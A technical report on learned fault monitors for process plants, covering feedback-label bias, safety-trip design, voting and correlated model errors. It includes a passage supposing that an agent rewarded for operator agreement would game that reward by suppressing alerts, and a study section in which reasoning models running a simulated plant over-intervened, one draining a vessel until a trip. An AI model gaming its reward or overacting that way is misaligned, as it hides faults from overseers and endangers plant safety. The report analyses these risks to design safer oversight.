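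The main dataset had 5,813 labelled days, including 307 anomalies. A classifier that combined two detectors reached an AUPRC of 0.837, compared with 0.792 for the better detector alone. To score each day, the researchers trained the classifier on all the other labelled days, including later ones, so a live system might do worse. When they applied the classifier to data from thermal power plants, its AUPRC fell by about a third, although those data contained only 12 anomalies.

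Vautier and colleagues also warn that past labels are biased towards the kinds of anomaly that people have already noticed, so they chose half of the system's 20 inputs using artificial anomalies. The reactor's more basic problem is that after five years it would have at most 60 real alerts, divided among several faults. A classifier trained on so few could easily learn patterns that arose by chance.

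A few studies use feedback as a reward. In *Automating the Deep Space Network Data Systems* (2025), which concerns the antennas that communicate with spacecraft, a learning agent uses factors such as wind and rain to judge whether an anomaly is real. Operators agree or disagree with its judgments, and the agent adjusts so that they agree more often. *A Multi-step and Resilient Predictive Q-learning Algorithm for IoT* (2020) lets operators of a water network change the reward for states they consider dangerous. *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) tunes controllers partly by asking people which of two results they prefer.

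The water and controller studies are about choosing actions or settings, so they are weak evidence for training a fault monitor this way. Rewarding agreement with operators is also risky, because if the agent loses reward for each alert an operator rejects but not for faults that nobody notices, it can increase its reward by raising fewer alerts.

### When a prevented upset looks like a false alarm

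The most serious problem is that the log records a correct alert as a false alarm when the operator prevents the upset, for example by starting the standby pump.

| Type of alert | Alerts | Upsets that follow | Entry in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fault, operator prevents the upset | 30 | 0 | False alarm |
| Real fault, upset happens anyway | 10 | 10 | Correct alert |
| No fault | 60 | 0 | False alarm |
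| Total | 100 | 10 | 10 correct, 90 false |

*Illustrative figures.*

The monitor's true precision is 40%, because 40 of the 100 alerts concerned real faults, but the precision calculated from the log is 10%. Using the log also underestimates the share of faults that the monitor catches. If ten more faults led to upsets without any alert, the monitor caught 40 of 50 faults, or 80%. But the log contains only 20 upsets, ten of which followed an alert, so the share calculated from it is 50%.

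Retraining on this log would make the monitor worse. If the 30 prevented upsets were all pump failures, the training data would contain 30 pump failures labelled as normal. The new model would learn not to alert operators to pump failures, the faults where alerts help most, but would still alert them to faults they can't fix in time.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, compare this to influenza vaccination. A high predicted risk leads to widespread vaccination, cases fall, and a new risk model fitted to the lower numbers might make vaccination look unnecessary. They prove that if people respond strongly enough to the predictions, repeated retraining can make the predictions alternate between two values forever.

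Suppose a certain pattern of readings at the reactor leads to an upset 40% of the time when nobody acts. Operators act whenever the predicted risk is above 20% and prevent three-quarters of the upsets.

| Model | Predicted risk | Operators' response | Upsets that follow the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | Act | 10% |
| First retraining | 10% | Do nothing | 40% |
| Second retraining | 40% | Act | 10% |

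*Illustrative figures.*

If the response is more gradual, the predictions can settle at a value in between. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies when this happens, and defines a stable point as one where predictions match the outcomes that follow from acting on them. A stable point is a sensible goal for some purposes. Liley and colleagues consider it undesirable, and they are right in the case of alarms. An operator deciding whether to start a pump needs to know what will happen if nobody starts it, but a stable prediction already includes the effect of the usual response.

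Some studies make this error when they score their models. *A two-level machine learning framework for predictive maintenance* (2022) counts any alarm on a machine that the crew replaced preventively as a false positive. The researchers could not know whether the machine would have failed, but counting every such alarm as wrong lowers a model's score even when the crew was right to replace the machine.

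Hospitals have the same problem with models that predict a patient's deterioration. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, took a published hospital model and altered its records as if staff had acted on its alerts and prevented some of the bad outcomes. The model's measured performance fell sharply, although its predictions had not changed. They propose a correction, which for the reactor's 100 alerts works out as:

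true precision = observed precision − (change in upsets caused by the monitor ÷ alerts)

= 0.10 − (−30 ÷ 100) = 0.40

The correction tracked the true values closely in simulations. But it depends on knowing that the monitor prevented 30 upsets, which the log doesn't record. Ansari and colleagues estimate this number from how often staff intervened before and after the model was introduced and how well the interventions worked. A hospital can base that estimate on thousands of patients, but the reactor has only a dozen upsets a year.

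A fall in measured performance can therefore be a good sign. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* reaches the same conclusion for medical models, and also shows that a model can keep its measured accuracy while its use does harm. At the reactor, an operator might respond to a false alert by adding too much cooling water. If that caused a real upset later, the log would record the alert as correct.

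### An unexplained false alarm at Blayais

The EDF study of clogged cooling-water filters may contain a real example. Parrino and colleagues had about 223,000 hourly records from the Blayais nuclear plant, each with 13 measurements. Eight were the pressure difference across the filter drums and how often it passed a threshold, for each of the four reactors. The other five were wind speed, water level at two distances from the site, and the flow of two rivers.

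They compared 19 detectors that stayed fixed after training with 10 that updated themselves as data arrived. All trained on the first quarter of the record, which included two of the six groups of shutdowns. The scoring gave credit for warnings up to three days before an event and none for late ones. The two groups had similar average scores, but the fixed detectors had a clearly higher median. The best detector, LODA, updated itself. Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues (2026) ran a wider benchmark, *In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?*, and also found that fixed detectors did better overall. Constant updating therefore doesn't guarantee better results, even without unreliable human answers.

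Averaging the scores of all 29 detectors gave a result among the six best. Averaging only the strongest few did better, and in one case beat every individual detector. Choosing the strongest few requires labelled events, which operators' feedback could help provide. But Parrino and colleagues don't describe a separate set of events for making the choice, so part of the gain may come from hindsight.

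They then looked at the highest peaks in the scores and tried to explain the false alarms that many detectors shared. On 20 March 2007, a high river flow followed by a peak spring tide created ideal conditions for clogging, but no reactor shut down. The researchers suggest that staff may have intervened in time. If they did, the detectors were right and the label is wrong, but it's also possible that the filters simply stayed clear. Nineteen years later, the researchers could only guess, because the shutdown record doesn't include what staff did to avoid a shutdown.

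Planned shutdowns of reactor 1 caused two false alarms, in July 2012 and July 2013, because they changed the readings without any clogging. The detectors had correctly found something unusual, but it was not the hazard that EDF cared about. Giving the monitor the maintenance schedule would remove this cause of false alarms without changing the threshold. Raising the threshold for all conditions would be a worse response, because it would also hide some real clogging.

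### Other errors in the answers

Operators mostly judge the alerts they receive, so their feedback contains little about faults the monitor missed. If the reactor's water-flow meter sticks at a normal value and the monitor raises no alert, operators have nothing to judge. The engineer will therefore see plenty of evidence for raising the alert threshold and almost none for lowering it.

A dismissal also doesn't reliably show that an alert was false. During a feed change, an operator may close an alert without checking anything. If four of the reactor's twelve real alerts each year come during feed changes and operators dismiss half of them, two real upsets enter the training data as normal. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes an operator who has a spare pump ready and ignores a warning to find out whether the old pump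 fails. The display should therefore record closing an alert separately from judging it false.

Workload records could help identify unreliable dismissals. Amazu and colleagues cite research that classified operators' workload from the number of alarms, the screens they opened and the values they entered. An engineer could exclude any dismissal made during a busy period unless the operator recorded a check. Excluding these dismissals would leave even fewer answers from operators during feed changes, when the reactor's monitor already performs worst.

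Crews on different shifts may disagree about what counts as an upset. One crew might treat a 3 °C rise after a feed surge as normal, while another logs it as a cooling problem. If the alert threshold is adjusted after every verdict, it would then rise and fall depending on which crew is working. To measure the disagreement, an engineer can ask both crews to judge the same 50 old alerts separately. If each crew calls 80% of them false, they would agree on 68% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so 75% agreement would show very little shared judgement.

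Production pressure biases operators' feedback. If marking an alert as true means slowing the reactor and explaining the lost output, an operator has a reason to mark it false. The supervisors at Buncefield were under pressure for storage space and did not always log when the gauge stuck. A plant can reduce this pressure by separating the judgment of whether an alert is true from the decision to slow down, and by having someone outside the production team review disputed cases.

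### Getting better labels

The first remedy is to record what operators did. The control system can automatically save every pump start and valve change within, say, 15 minutes after an alert, so operators don't have to write anything. But these records show only that somebody acted, not whether the alert was correct, since an operator may start the standby pump as a precaution after every alert, including false ones.

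The log also needs an "averted" label for cases where separate evidence confirms the fault. At the reactor, a flow meter reading showing that the water had stopped before the operator started the pump would be enough. If the operator's action removed the evidence, the entry should stay "unknown". Suppose that evidence confirms 24 of the 30 averted upsets, and that operators also acted on 15 of the 60 false alerts, leaving no evidence either way. With 34 alerts confirmed as real and 21 unknown, precision lies between 34% and 55%. That range is wide but contains the true 40%, while the original log's 10% is far outside it. The engineer should leave the unknown cases out of the training data or test how much the model changes when they are labeled real rather than false.

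Experts can resolve some unknown cases later, using maintenance findings and laboratory results that weren't available during the shift. They should judge the evidence before they see the monitor's score, or they may simply agree with it. Review takes time and can't recover evidence that nobody saved, as the 2007 case at Blayais shows. The review should happen within days, while the operators still remember why they acted.

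Engineers can also simulate what would have happened without the intervention. They start a model of the reactor from the readings at the time of the alert, leave the standby pump off and see whether the temperature reaches 130 °C. The result depends on the model's accuracy. Vyas and Mercangöz used an exact copy of their simulated plant, which is impossible with a real reactor. If the engineers' model overestimates cooling by 10%, they will label some averted upsets as false alarms, and retraining will add the model's error to the monitor.

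To find missed faults, someone has to examine periods that the monitor did not flag. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, have experts check every flagged case and a random share *p* of the others. Each missed case that they find in the random sample counts 1/*p* times, to represent the ones they did not check. The method makes the threshold less strict only when it can show, with a margin for error, that the share of missed abnormal cases stays below a set limit, such as 5%. (The paper calls these misses "false positives", the reverse of the usage here.)

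The method stayed within the limit in tests on simulated data and images, but the reactor has too few faults for it. For 95% confidence, the guarantee begins only after experts have identified about 880 abnormal cases, which would take more than 70 years at twelve upsets a year. The guarantee also assumes conditions stay the same. *ASAT* (2025), a later version that updates the scores as well as the threshold, assumes the experts' labels are correct and leaves mistaken labels to future work.

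Random checks are still useful for slow faults. If a reviewer checks 2% of the unflagged hours, four weeks of fouling would account for about 13 of the sampled hours, and a heat balance on any of them could reveal the fouling. If the monitor misses four short upsets a year, the same reviewer reads about 175 hours of records and has only an 8% chance of finding one, which the formula then counts as 50. For short upsets, the engineer will learn more from the ordinary alarm log and from hours when the score came close to the threshold.

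Alerts that nobody saw provide the cleanest evidence, because they cannot have changed the outcome. Liley and colleagues suggest permanently keeping a group of cases whose alerts are not shown. Ansari and colleagues discuss withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients, but warn that this may put those patients at risk. Withholding an alert about lost cooling would be just as hard to defend. A plant could withhold some advice about fouling, as long as the fixed cleaning schedule continues. The engineer should also keep the data from the reactor's six-month silent trial as an unaltered test for every retrained model, although it contains only about six upsets.

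### Why safety limits need an engineer

Operators' feedback may adjust when the monitor interrupts them, within a range set by an engineer. It should never automatically adjust the 140 °C trip limit. Engineers set that limit from the chemistry of the reaction, the strength of the vessel and the time the shutdown takes to work, and an operator's judgment of an alert contains no information about these.

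Suppose operators complain about spurious trips and a learning rule raises the limit to 145 °C. After a loss of cooling, the trip would act at 12.5 minutes instead of 10, leaving 2.5 minutes before the relief valve opens. If operating the shutdown valve and cooling the vessel takes 4 minutes, the trip would be too late. This might go unnoticed for years, because the cooling fails only once in a decade. Meanwhile, almost all the feedback would be about spurious trips, and each complaint would raise the limit further.

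Vyas and Mercangöz similarly restrict an AI agent that proposes actions on their simulated plant. It can request new control targets within fixed ranges, but it cannot retune the controllers, change protection limits or bypass the safety instrumented system. A feedback program at the reactor needs the same restriction, enforced by giving it no write access to those settings. Repeated spurious trips are a good reason for an engineer to examine the sensor, recalculate the time available and, if the evidence supports it, approve and test a new limit.

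## Connecting a learned monitor to an automatic shutdown

A company could let the monitor stop the reactor before the temperature reaches the fixed 140 °C trip limit. The company would then need a rule for how certain the monitor must be to trigger a shutdown, and a design that keeps the existing trip working when the monitor is wrong.

### When stopping is worth the cost

The monitor should stop the reactor when the expected loss from continuing is greater than the cost of stopping. Suppose a shutdown costs $200,000 in lost production and restart work, and an unchecked runaway costs $20 million. If the reactor had no other protection, the expected loss from continuing would be $20 million times the chance of a runaway, which exceeds $200,000 once that chance passes 1%.

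But the reactor already has a safety instrumented system (SIS) with a PFD of 0.01. If the monitor waits and a runaway develops, the plant pays for a trip 99 times in 100 and for an accident once. With *p* as the chance of a runaway if nobody intervenes:

expected cost of waiting = p × (0.99 × $200,000 + 0.01 × $20,000,000) = p × $398,000

A $200,000 shutdown is now worth ordering only when *p* is above about 50%. An early, controlled stop may cost less than a sudden trip. If it costs $50,000, it is worth ordering when *p* is above about 13%.

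| Protection beneath the monitor | Threshold for a $200,000 shutdown | Threshold for a $50,000 controlled stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.25% |
| SIS with a PFD of 0.1 | 9% | 2.3% |
| SIS with a PFD of 0.01 | 50% | 13% |
| SIS with a PFD of 0.001 | 91% | 23% |

*Illustrative figures, ignoring the operator and the relief valve.*

The better the SIS, the less reason there is for the monitor to act first, unless the fault also disables the SIS. If the monitor provides good evidence that the thermometer that triggers the trip is stuck, the first row applies, and even a small chance of a runaway justifies shutting down.

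The calculation also depends on whether the operator can fix the problem. If an operator who receives an alert fixes it nine times in ten at little cost, waiting costs on average at most a tenth of $398,000, or $39,800. A controlled stop costs more than that, so the monitor should alert the operator and leave the reactor running. An automatic stop makes economic sense mainly when the operator has no time to respond or has not answered the alert.

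The monitor can also wait for more readings before starting a shutdown. It flags a loss of cooling after 1.5 minutes, 8.5 minutes before the trip. If a controlled stop takes 5 minutes, the monitor can collect readings for up to 3.5 minutes and still complete the stop before the trip. In those 3.5 minutes, a real loss of cooling will raise the temperature by another 7 °C, and many false alarms will disappear.

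These calculations cover only money. Where people could be hurt, the company must first meet its risk target, and can then use the cost rule only to choose among designs that meet it.

### Turning a score into a probability

An anomaly score can't be used directly in the rule, which requires a probability. Within its agreed alert limit, the reactor's monitor raises about 640 alerts in ten years that are false or caused by minor upsets, and one caused by a real loss of cooling. An alert by itself therefore means about a 0.16% chance of a runaway, which is too low to justify even the $50,000 stop on a reactor with no other protection.

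A classifier's output, a number between 0 and 1, depends on how common faults were in its training data. *Productivity Enhancement by Prediction of Liquid Steel Breakout during Continuous Casting Process* (Ansari, Chattopadhyaya and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that predicts breakouts at a steel caster in Bokaro, India. In a breakout, molten steel escapes through the thin solid shell that forms around it. The prepared data had 505 samples, including 100 breakouts. The network signals a breakout when its output passes 0.5, the software's default.

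Breakouts are far rarer in normal casting than one sample in five. An engineer can correct for this using odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

corrected odds = model's odds × (odds in service ÷ odds in training data)

Suppose one sample in 10,000 precedes a breakout in service. An output of 0.5 means odds of 1, and the corrected odds are 1 × (1/9,999 ÷ 100/405), or about 0.0004, so the chance of a breakout is about 0.04%. A threshold of 0.5 may still work well if the network gives almost every normal sample an output near zero, but using 0.5 as the probability of a breakout in a cost calculation would greatly overstate the risk.

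Even after this correction, someone has to check that the predicted probabilities match what happens. When a model predicts a 20% chance of an event, the event should happen about one time in five. A steel plant can check this against a few years of recorded breakouts. The reactor loses its cooling once a decade, so its engineers can't verify a predicted 50% from experience. They can set a threshold by counting false alerts, and should treat any probability as a rough guide.

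### The risks of stopping and restarting

A reactor can keep heating up after it is stopped, and the plant later has to restart it. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) points out that process-safety incidents concentrate in startups and shutdowns, and cites industry guidelines on the subject.

Spurious trips can reduce safety as well as production. In *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, Ye (2020) explains that people make mistakes while they investigate and restart, and that operators who stop trusting a trip may bypass it, sometimes permanently. The process-industry standard IEC 61511 requires engineers to specify a maximum spurious trip rate for every safety function, but Ye finds that they often overlook this requirement because they focus on the probability of failure on demand (PFD).

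The added risk can easily outweigh the benefit. Suppose the monitor causes ten spurious trips a year, and one restart in 100,000 leads to a serious accident. That would add an average of one serious accident every 10,000 years, which is also how often the reactor currently depends on its relief valve as the last defence. If one restart in 1,000 led to a serious accident, the monitor would add one every 100 years.

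A restart is also when the monitor is least reliable, because it has few startups to learn from. If it can trip the reactor during startup, one spurious trip may lead to another. To avoid this, the plant can disable the monitor's trip until production is steady, as long as the ordinary trip stays active throughout.

### Three ways to connect the monitor

The monitor may add a trip but must never block one. The engineer gives the monitor its own signal for stopping the feed and no access to the SIS's limits, logic or bypass switches. If the monitor crashes or misses an abnormal condition, the SIS still trips the reactor at 140 °C.

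A manager who is tired of spurious trips may propose the reverse, with the SIS acting only if the monitor agrees. If the monitor misses 10% of real faults, the combined trip fails when the SIS fails or when the monitor does:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.109

The new arrangement would fail about eleven times as often as the SIS alone. It would also make the model part of the safety function, so the company would have to prove that the model meets the requirements for that role.

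The one-way rule covers only the signals. If the monitor and the SIS close the same feed valve, neither can close it once it seizes. If the monitor's false trips annoy operators enough, they may bypass the SIS by mistake.

A company can reduce false trips by requiring a second signal before the monitor acts. For the reactor, this could be a full minute of low cooling-water flow, measured by a meter that the monitor does not read. The delay matters because a minor upset can also interrupt the flow briefly. Suppose the meter confirms 99% of real cooling losses and 0.1% of the monitor's other alerts. Over ten years, the 640 other alerts would produce an average of 0.64 needless stops, compared with 0.99 correct ones. The chance that a confirmed alert is real is then 61%, enough to justify a $200,000 shutdown. If the meter confirms 1% of the other alerts, the chance falls to 13%, which barely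 justifies the controlled stop.

Requiring two signals means missing more faults. If the monitor misses 10% and the flow meter 1%, the pair misses about 11%. The company can accept this because the SIS remains as a backup, which is another reason to keep the SIS independent of the monitor. The company should also consider whether it needs the monitor at all, since the flow meter alone would catch 99% of these losses. Adding the monitor screens out the meter's false readings but leaves an extra 10% or so of real losses to the SIS.

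The monitor could also trigger smaller actions before a full shutdown. Each stage in the table is worth including only if the extra runaways it prevents justify its extra cost over the previous stage.

| Stage | Cost | Runaways prevented | Worth choosing over the previous stage when the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the feed | $2,000 | 50% | 1% |
| Hold, with the feed off and the stirrer running | $10,000 | 80% | 7% |
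| Controlled stop | $50,000 | All | 50% |

*Illustrative figures, with an SIS of PFD 0.01 beneath the monitor.*

If the only alternative is to do nothing, a controlled stop is worth ordering once the probability of a runaway reaches 13%. If a $10,000 hold is also available and would prevent four-fifths of runaways, the threshold for a stop rises to 50%, because the stop costs $40,000 more and its only added benefit is preventing the remaining fifth. Using the hold as a first stage therefore lets the monitor act on weaker evidence and makes controlled stops rarer.

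Even small actions need testing. Cold feed absorbs heat in some reactors, so reducing it can warm the contents at first. The sequence also has to fit the time available. If the monitor reduces the feed at 1.5 minutes and allows two minutes for each stage to work, it reaches the controlled stop at 5.5 minutes, 4.5 minutes before the trip. If the temperature rise is accelerating, the monitor should skip the earlier stages.

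### The supervisor, limiter, vote and backup

The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 suggests three patterns for building protection around a learned model, as summarised in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026). One adds a backup that uses no AI, another restricts the model to a safe set of actions, and the third compares or combines the outputs of several models. Designers can use the patterns separately or together.

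Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, show an adapted diagram that joins these patterns in one chain. The models' outputs go to a vote, the result passes through limiting logic, and a switch can replace it with the output of the backup. A supervisor compares the outputs with a safe range and controls both the limits and the switch. At the reactor, the parts could work as follows:

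| Part | At the reactor |
|---|---|
| Learned models | PCA on the plant's sensors and a forecaster for the temperature |
| Vote | Calls for action only if both models flag the fault |
| Limiter | Allows a feed reduction, a hold or a stop, but never more feed or less cooling |
| Supervisor | Rejects the models' output if readings are missing or the requested action is out of range |
| Non-AI backup | Turns the feed off at 135 °C, using a fixed rule and a separate thermometer |

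*Illustrative design. The SIS, with its 140 °C limit, stays outside this chain.*

The backup is deliberately simple. The diagram shows it as passive, with limited functions, and one slide describes its job as reaching a safe state and "not much more".

This arrangement is better at catching harmful actions than missed faults. The limiter blocks a request for more feed during a cooling failure. But if the model misses the failure and requests nothing, its output is within every limit, and neither the limiter nor a simple range check will trigger. Only a part that checks the process independently of the model, such as the fixed rule at 135 °C, can cover that case.

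Myklebust and colleagues propose having a person supervise the model, partly to build trust, with a separate component to watch the model's inputs and performance. A person can judge over several days whether a model has become unreliable. But during a loss of cooling, the person may need about 2.5 minutes just to diagnose the problem, so an automatic supervisor has to handle the fast decisions.

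Flehmig and colleagues apply a version of the design to ships that take on compressed hydrogen. Two learned models estimate a leak's size and forecast how the gas will spread, so that operators can act early. If the concentration reaches the lower limit at which hydrogen can burn, about 4% in air, a conventional controller shuts down the transfer whatever the models predict. They omit the design's non-AI backup because the models are not part of the safety function. This is usage level D on the technical report's scale, for AI that cannot affect the safety function. Level A1, at the other end, covers AI that makes automated decisions within a safety function.

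But their design allows the forecast and the emergency shutdown to use the same sensors. A sensor that reads too low could then cause errors in both, even if their logic is completely separate. The researchers tested the models on hydrogen releases in an open-ended channel, so the study does not show how the whole system would perform on a ship.

Myklebust and colleagues expect companies to put AI inside a safety function only "in rare cases". A monitor that can hold the reactor's feed through the ordinary control system, but cannot affect the SIS, would probably not be part of a safety function.

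### Voting among sensors

Plants have long used voting to make trips more reliable. A one-out-of-one (1oo1) arrangement has a single device. A one-out-of-two (1oo2) arrangement trips when either of two devices signals a trip, and a two-out-of-three (2oo3) arrangement trips when any two of three do.

| Voting | PFD | Spurious trips a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | λτ/2 | s |
| 1oo2 | ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2 | 2s |
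| 2oo3 | ((1 − β)λτ)² + βλτ/2 | 6(1 − β)²s²m + βs |

The PFD formulas follow *Calculation of PFD using RBD* by Lundteigen and Rausand, and the spurious-trip formulas come from Ye. Each device has λ hidden dangerous failures and sends *s* false trip signals a year. Tests are τ years apart, repairs take *m* years, and β is the share of failures that affect all the devices at once.

A single device that fails between tests stays broken for half the interval on average, which gives the term λτ/2. With 2oo3 voting, a spurious trip requires a false signal from one of the three devices (3*s*) and another from one of the remaining two (2*s*) before anyone repairs the first, which gives 6*s*²*m*. The terms with β on its own cover common-cause failures, such as a calibration mistake that affects every thermometer.

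Suppose each of the reactor's thermometers has 0.006 hidden failures and 0.1 false calls a year. Staff test the thermometers yearly and repair them within a day, and β is 10%.

| Voting | PFD of the thermometers | With no common cause | Average time between spurious trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 10 years |
| 1oo2 | 0.00031 | 0.000012 | 5 years |
| 2oo3 | 0.00033 | 0.000036 | About 100 years |

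*Illustrative figures. The last column includes common-cause failures.*

Adding a second thermometer that can trip the plant on its own cuts the PFD by a factor of about ten but doubles the spurious trips. Three thermometers with 2oo3 voting keep nearly all of that safety gain and cause far fewer spurious trips. Using two thermometers and requiring both to agree would also make spurious trips rare, but it would roughly double the PFD to 0.006, because a failure of either thermometer could then prevent a trip.

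Common-cause failures account for about 90% of the PFD in the 2oo3 arrangement. Lundteigen and Rausand get about 87% in an example with slightly different figures. Once a plant has three thermometers of the same kind, it gains more by using a different kind or a different maintenance crew than by adding a fourth.

Voting among sensors also doesn't make the valve more reliable. Engineers calculate the PFD of a complete trip by adding the PFDs of the sensors, the logic and the valve. If the logic contributes 0.001 and the valve 0.006, replacing one thermometer with three lowers the total from 0.01 to only 0.0073.

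### Why similar models fail together

These formulas do not apply to learned models, because they describe devices that break at random times, stay broken until the next test and work again after repair. A model that cannot recognise a cooling failure during a feed change will miss it every time, and an annual hardware test will not fix that. A more useful measure for models is the share of real faults they miss.

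Suppose two models each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both models miss 1% of faults (0.1 × 0.1). If half of the faults that one model misses are also missed by the other, both miss 5% (0.1 × 0.5). Adding the second model then halves the number of missed faults, whereas a company that assumed independence would expect a tenfold reduction.

A majority vote among three such models may do little better than a single model. If each model misses 10% of faults and the misses are independent, the vote misses 2.8%. If all three share half their misses and the rest are independent, the vote misses about 5.8%. Voting also can't block a false alarm that all three models share, such as when a hot afternoon sets off false alarms in all of them.

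Software engineers met this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the computer takes a majority vote of the results. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs developed independently also fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the programs in that experiment failed together significantly more often than chance would explain. Later work traced some shared failures to gaps and ambiguities in the specification. Another study found that several versions can still be useful without independence, so a vote can be worth using despite shared misses, though they are a reason to claim less for it.

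Modern language models show a similar pattern in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which compares their answers to legal questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote could not identify which one.

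Choosing more accurate models does not remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models that share a developer or basic design. Running one model several times helps even less than combining different models. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), repeated samples from one model behaved almost like copies of each other, and different models still had substantially correlated errors.

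These percentages come from legal questions and do not apply to a plant, but the reasons for shared errors do. Two monitors trained on the reactor's records learn the same pattern of normal operation, use the same thermometers, and have the same faults hidden from them by the controller. Tests on plant data also found shared errors. All 11 of Blakely's detectors missed replayed readings, and many of the 29 that EDF tried raised the same false alarms at Blayais.

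An engineer can measure how often both models miss the same fault by inserting the same 100 faults into the data for each. If each model misses ten and their misses are independent, about one fault should be missed by both. Five or six would show that the models share a weakness. The engineer should count each type of fault separately, because two models can be independent on average and still both miss every stuck flow meter.

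Safety engineers have better evidence for ordinary equipment than for learned models. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) derives values of β from operating experience, which a newly trained model lacks. Combining different kinds of evidence is therefore safer than combining similar models. PCA, a heat balance and a separate flow meter share fewer weaknesses than three neural networks trained on the same table of data.

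### A reasoning model in charge of a simulated plant

Alhazmi, who works at the Saudi chemical company SABIC, used large reasoning models to manage faults on the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant. These are language models that work through intermediate steps before they answer, and he gave them much more freedom than a trip has. They had no special training for the task. At each call, they received a summary of alarms, trends and the time left before each limit was reached, and had to name the cause and choose one action.

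The model could change one of nine control targets, switch on either of two sets of ready-made control loops, or start a prepared procedure, such as a 25% or 50% cut in production, a step to lower the pressure or a move to the lowest stable rate. It could also do nothing or order a shutdown, but it could not move valves directly. Software checked every action against fixed limits. For some actions, it also ran a six-hour simulation and rejected the action if the simulation predicted that it would trip the plant.

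The test had 13 scenarios, each run three times with different sensor noise, for a total of 39 episodes. Under basic control, the plant stayed within its limits in 24 episodes and tripped in the other 15, which were the safety cases. It stayed within its limits in all 39 under Claude Sonnet-5 set to reason at length, under DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and under the advanced control that engineers had designed for the plant. Sonnet-5 with less reasoning kept it within its limits in 38 episodes, and GLM-5.2 did so in 37.

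A fixed table of rules did as well as the main model on the safety episodes. It used the same summary and actions as the model, and followed generic instructions such as cutting production when the pressure became critical. The model was better at diagnosis, naming the cause in all 15 safety episodes, compared with only 2 for the table.

That gap is real, but the scoring somewhat favored the model. An episode counted as correct if any of up to 12 answers named the cause, and Alhazmi reports that the final answers were less accurate. The table reacted to alarm limits and did not diagnose faults. A correct diagnosis would still help the crew repair the fault. But the result is a weak reason to trust the model with a shutdown, since a much simpler program protected this plant equally well.

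The experiment does not test whether a model can judge when to shut down. Alhazmi chose only safety cases that the advanced control could handle, so every case was recoverable. An orderly shutdown counted as a failure, as did a trip, and the model was instructed not to shut down if it predicted that the problem would peak below the limit. No episode under a model's control ended in an orderly shutdown. A test of this judgement would need to include some faults that no adjustment can fix, and to score a timely shutdown above an accident. The reactor's costs of $50,000, $200,000 and $20 million are one possible scale for the scores.

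The models tended to intervene too often. Across the four model setups, they acted in 42 of the 60 episodes that needed no action. In 41 of these the action did no serious harm, but in the other, GLM-5.2 mistook a passing disturbance for several simultaneous faults and drained a vessel until the plant tripped. If the models had shut the plant down each time they acted, there would have been 42 spurious shutdowns.

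The software checks mattered less than expected. When Alhazmi removed them, Sonnet-5 still kept the plant within its limits in all 39 episodes. This supports his view that the model made good decisions without them, but it also means the main experiment hardly tested whether the checks can stop bad decisions. In GLM-5.2's two failures, each action passed the checks, and the sequence of actions caused the harm. The simulation used for checking also did not include the true disturbance, so an action could pass and later contribute to a trip. A limiter at the reactor should therefore restrict the total change over an hour as well as the size of each step.

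The system's slow pace would also be a problem. Each action took effect three minutes after the model's call, and the software required at least 15 minutes between calls. After a loss of reactor cooling, the model could make only one decision before the trip. Alhazmi leaves the plant's safety instrumented system in place beneath the model and claims no safety integrity level for the model.

### Learned trips in service

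There appears to be no published account of a learned model with authority to trip a continuous chemical plant. Companies rarely publish their shutdown logic, so such a system could exist, but nobody can cite its record as evidence.

The closest industrial case is the caster at Bokaro. When the neural network predicts a breakout, it signals a programmable controller. Rather than fully tripping the caster, the controller slows the casting to 0.1 metres a minute so that the shell has time to solidify. Ansari, Chattopadhyaya and colleagues report that in field use the network detected every breakout, with a false-alarm frequency of 0.113%. Their earlier test used 15% of the 505 samples, or about 76, of which only about 15 would be breakouts. A network that detects all 15 could still miss up to 18% of breakouts in general.

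Fixed rules have also done well at this job. *An Intelligent Logic-Based Mold Breakout Prediction System Algorithm* (2022) uses Bokaro's breakout records and describes a system that compares temperatures at different heights in the mould. The system detected all 13 breakouts in a steel plant. According to the paper, breakouts still happen after alarms because the alarm comes too late or the control system slows the caster badly. The paper also lists conditions in which an alarm does not stop the caster, including the first two metres of a cast. These rules fail during unsteady operation, much as the reactor's monitor fails when the feed changes.

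One careful way to introduce such a system is to run it alongside the conventional alarm. SIENA's *Alarm Identification with SENECA*, from an older European project, describes a neural network that ran this way on a caster for several months. Both systems detected all the real ruptures, but the network detected them up to 14 seconds earlier and raised considerably fewer false alarms.

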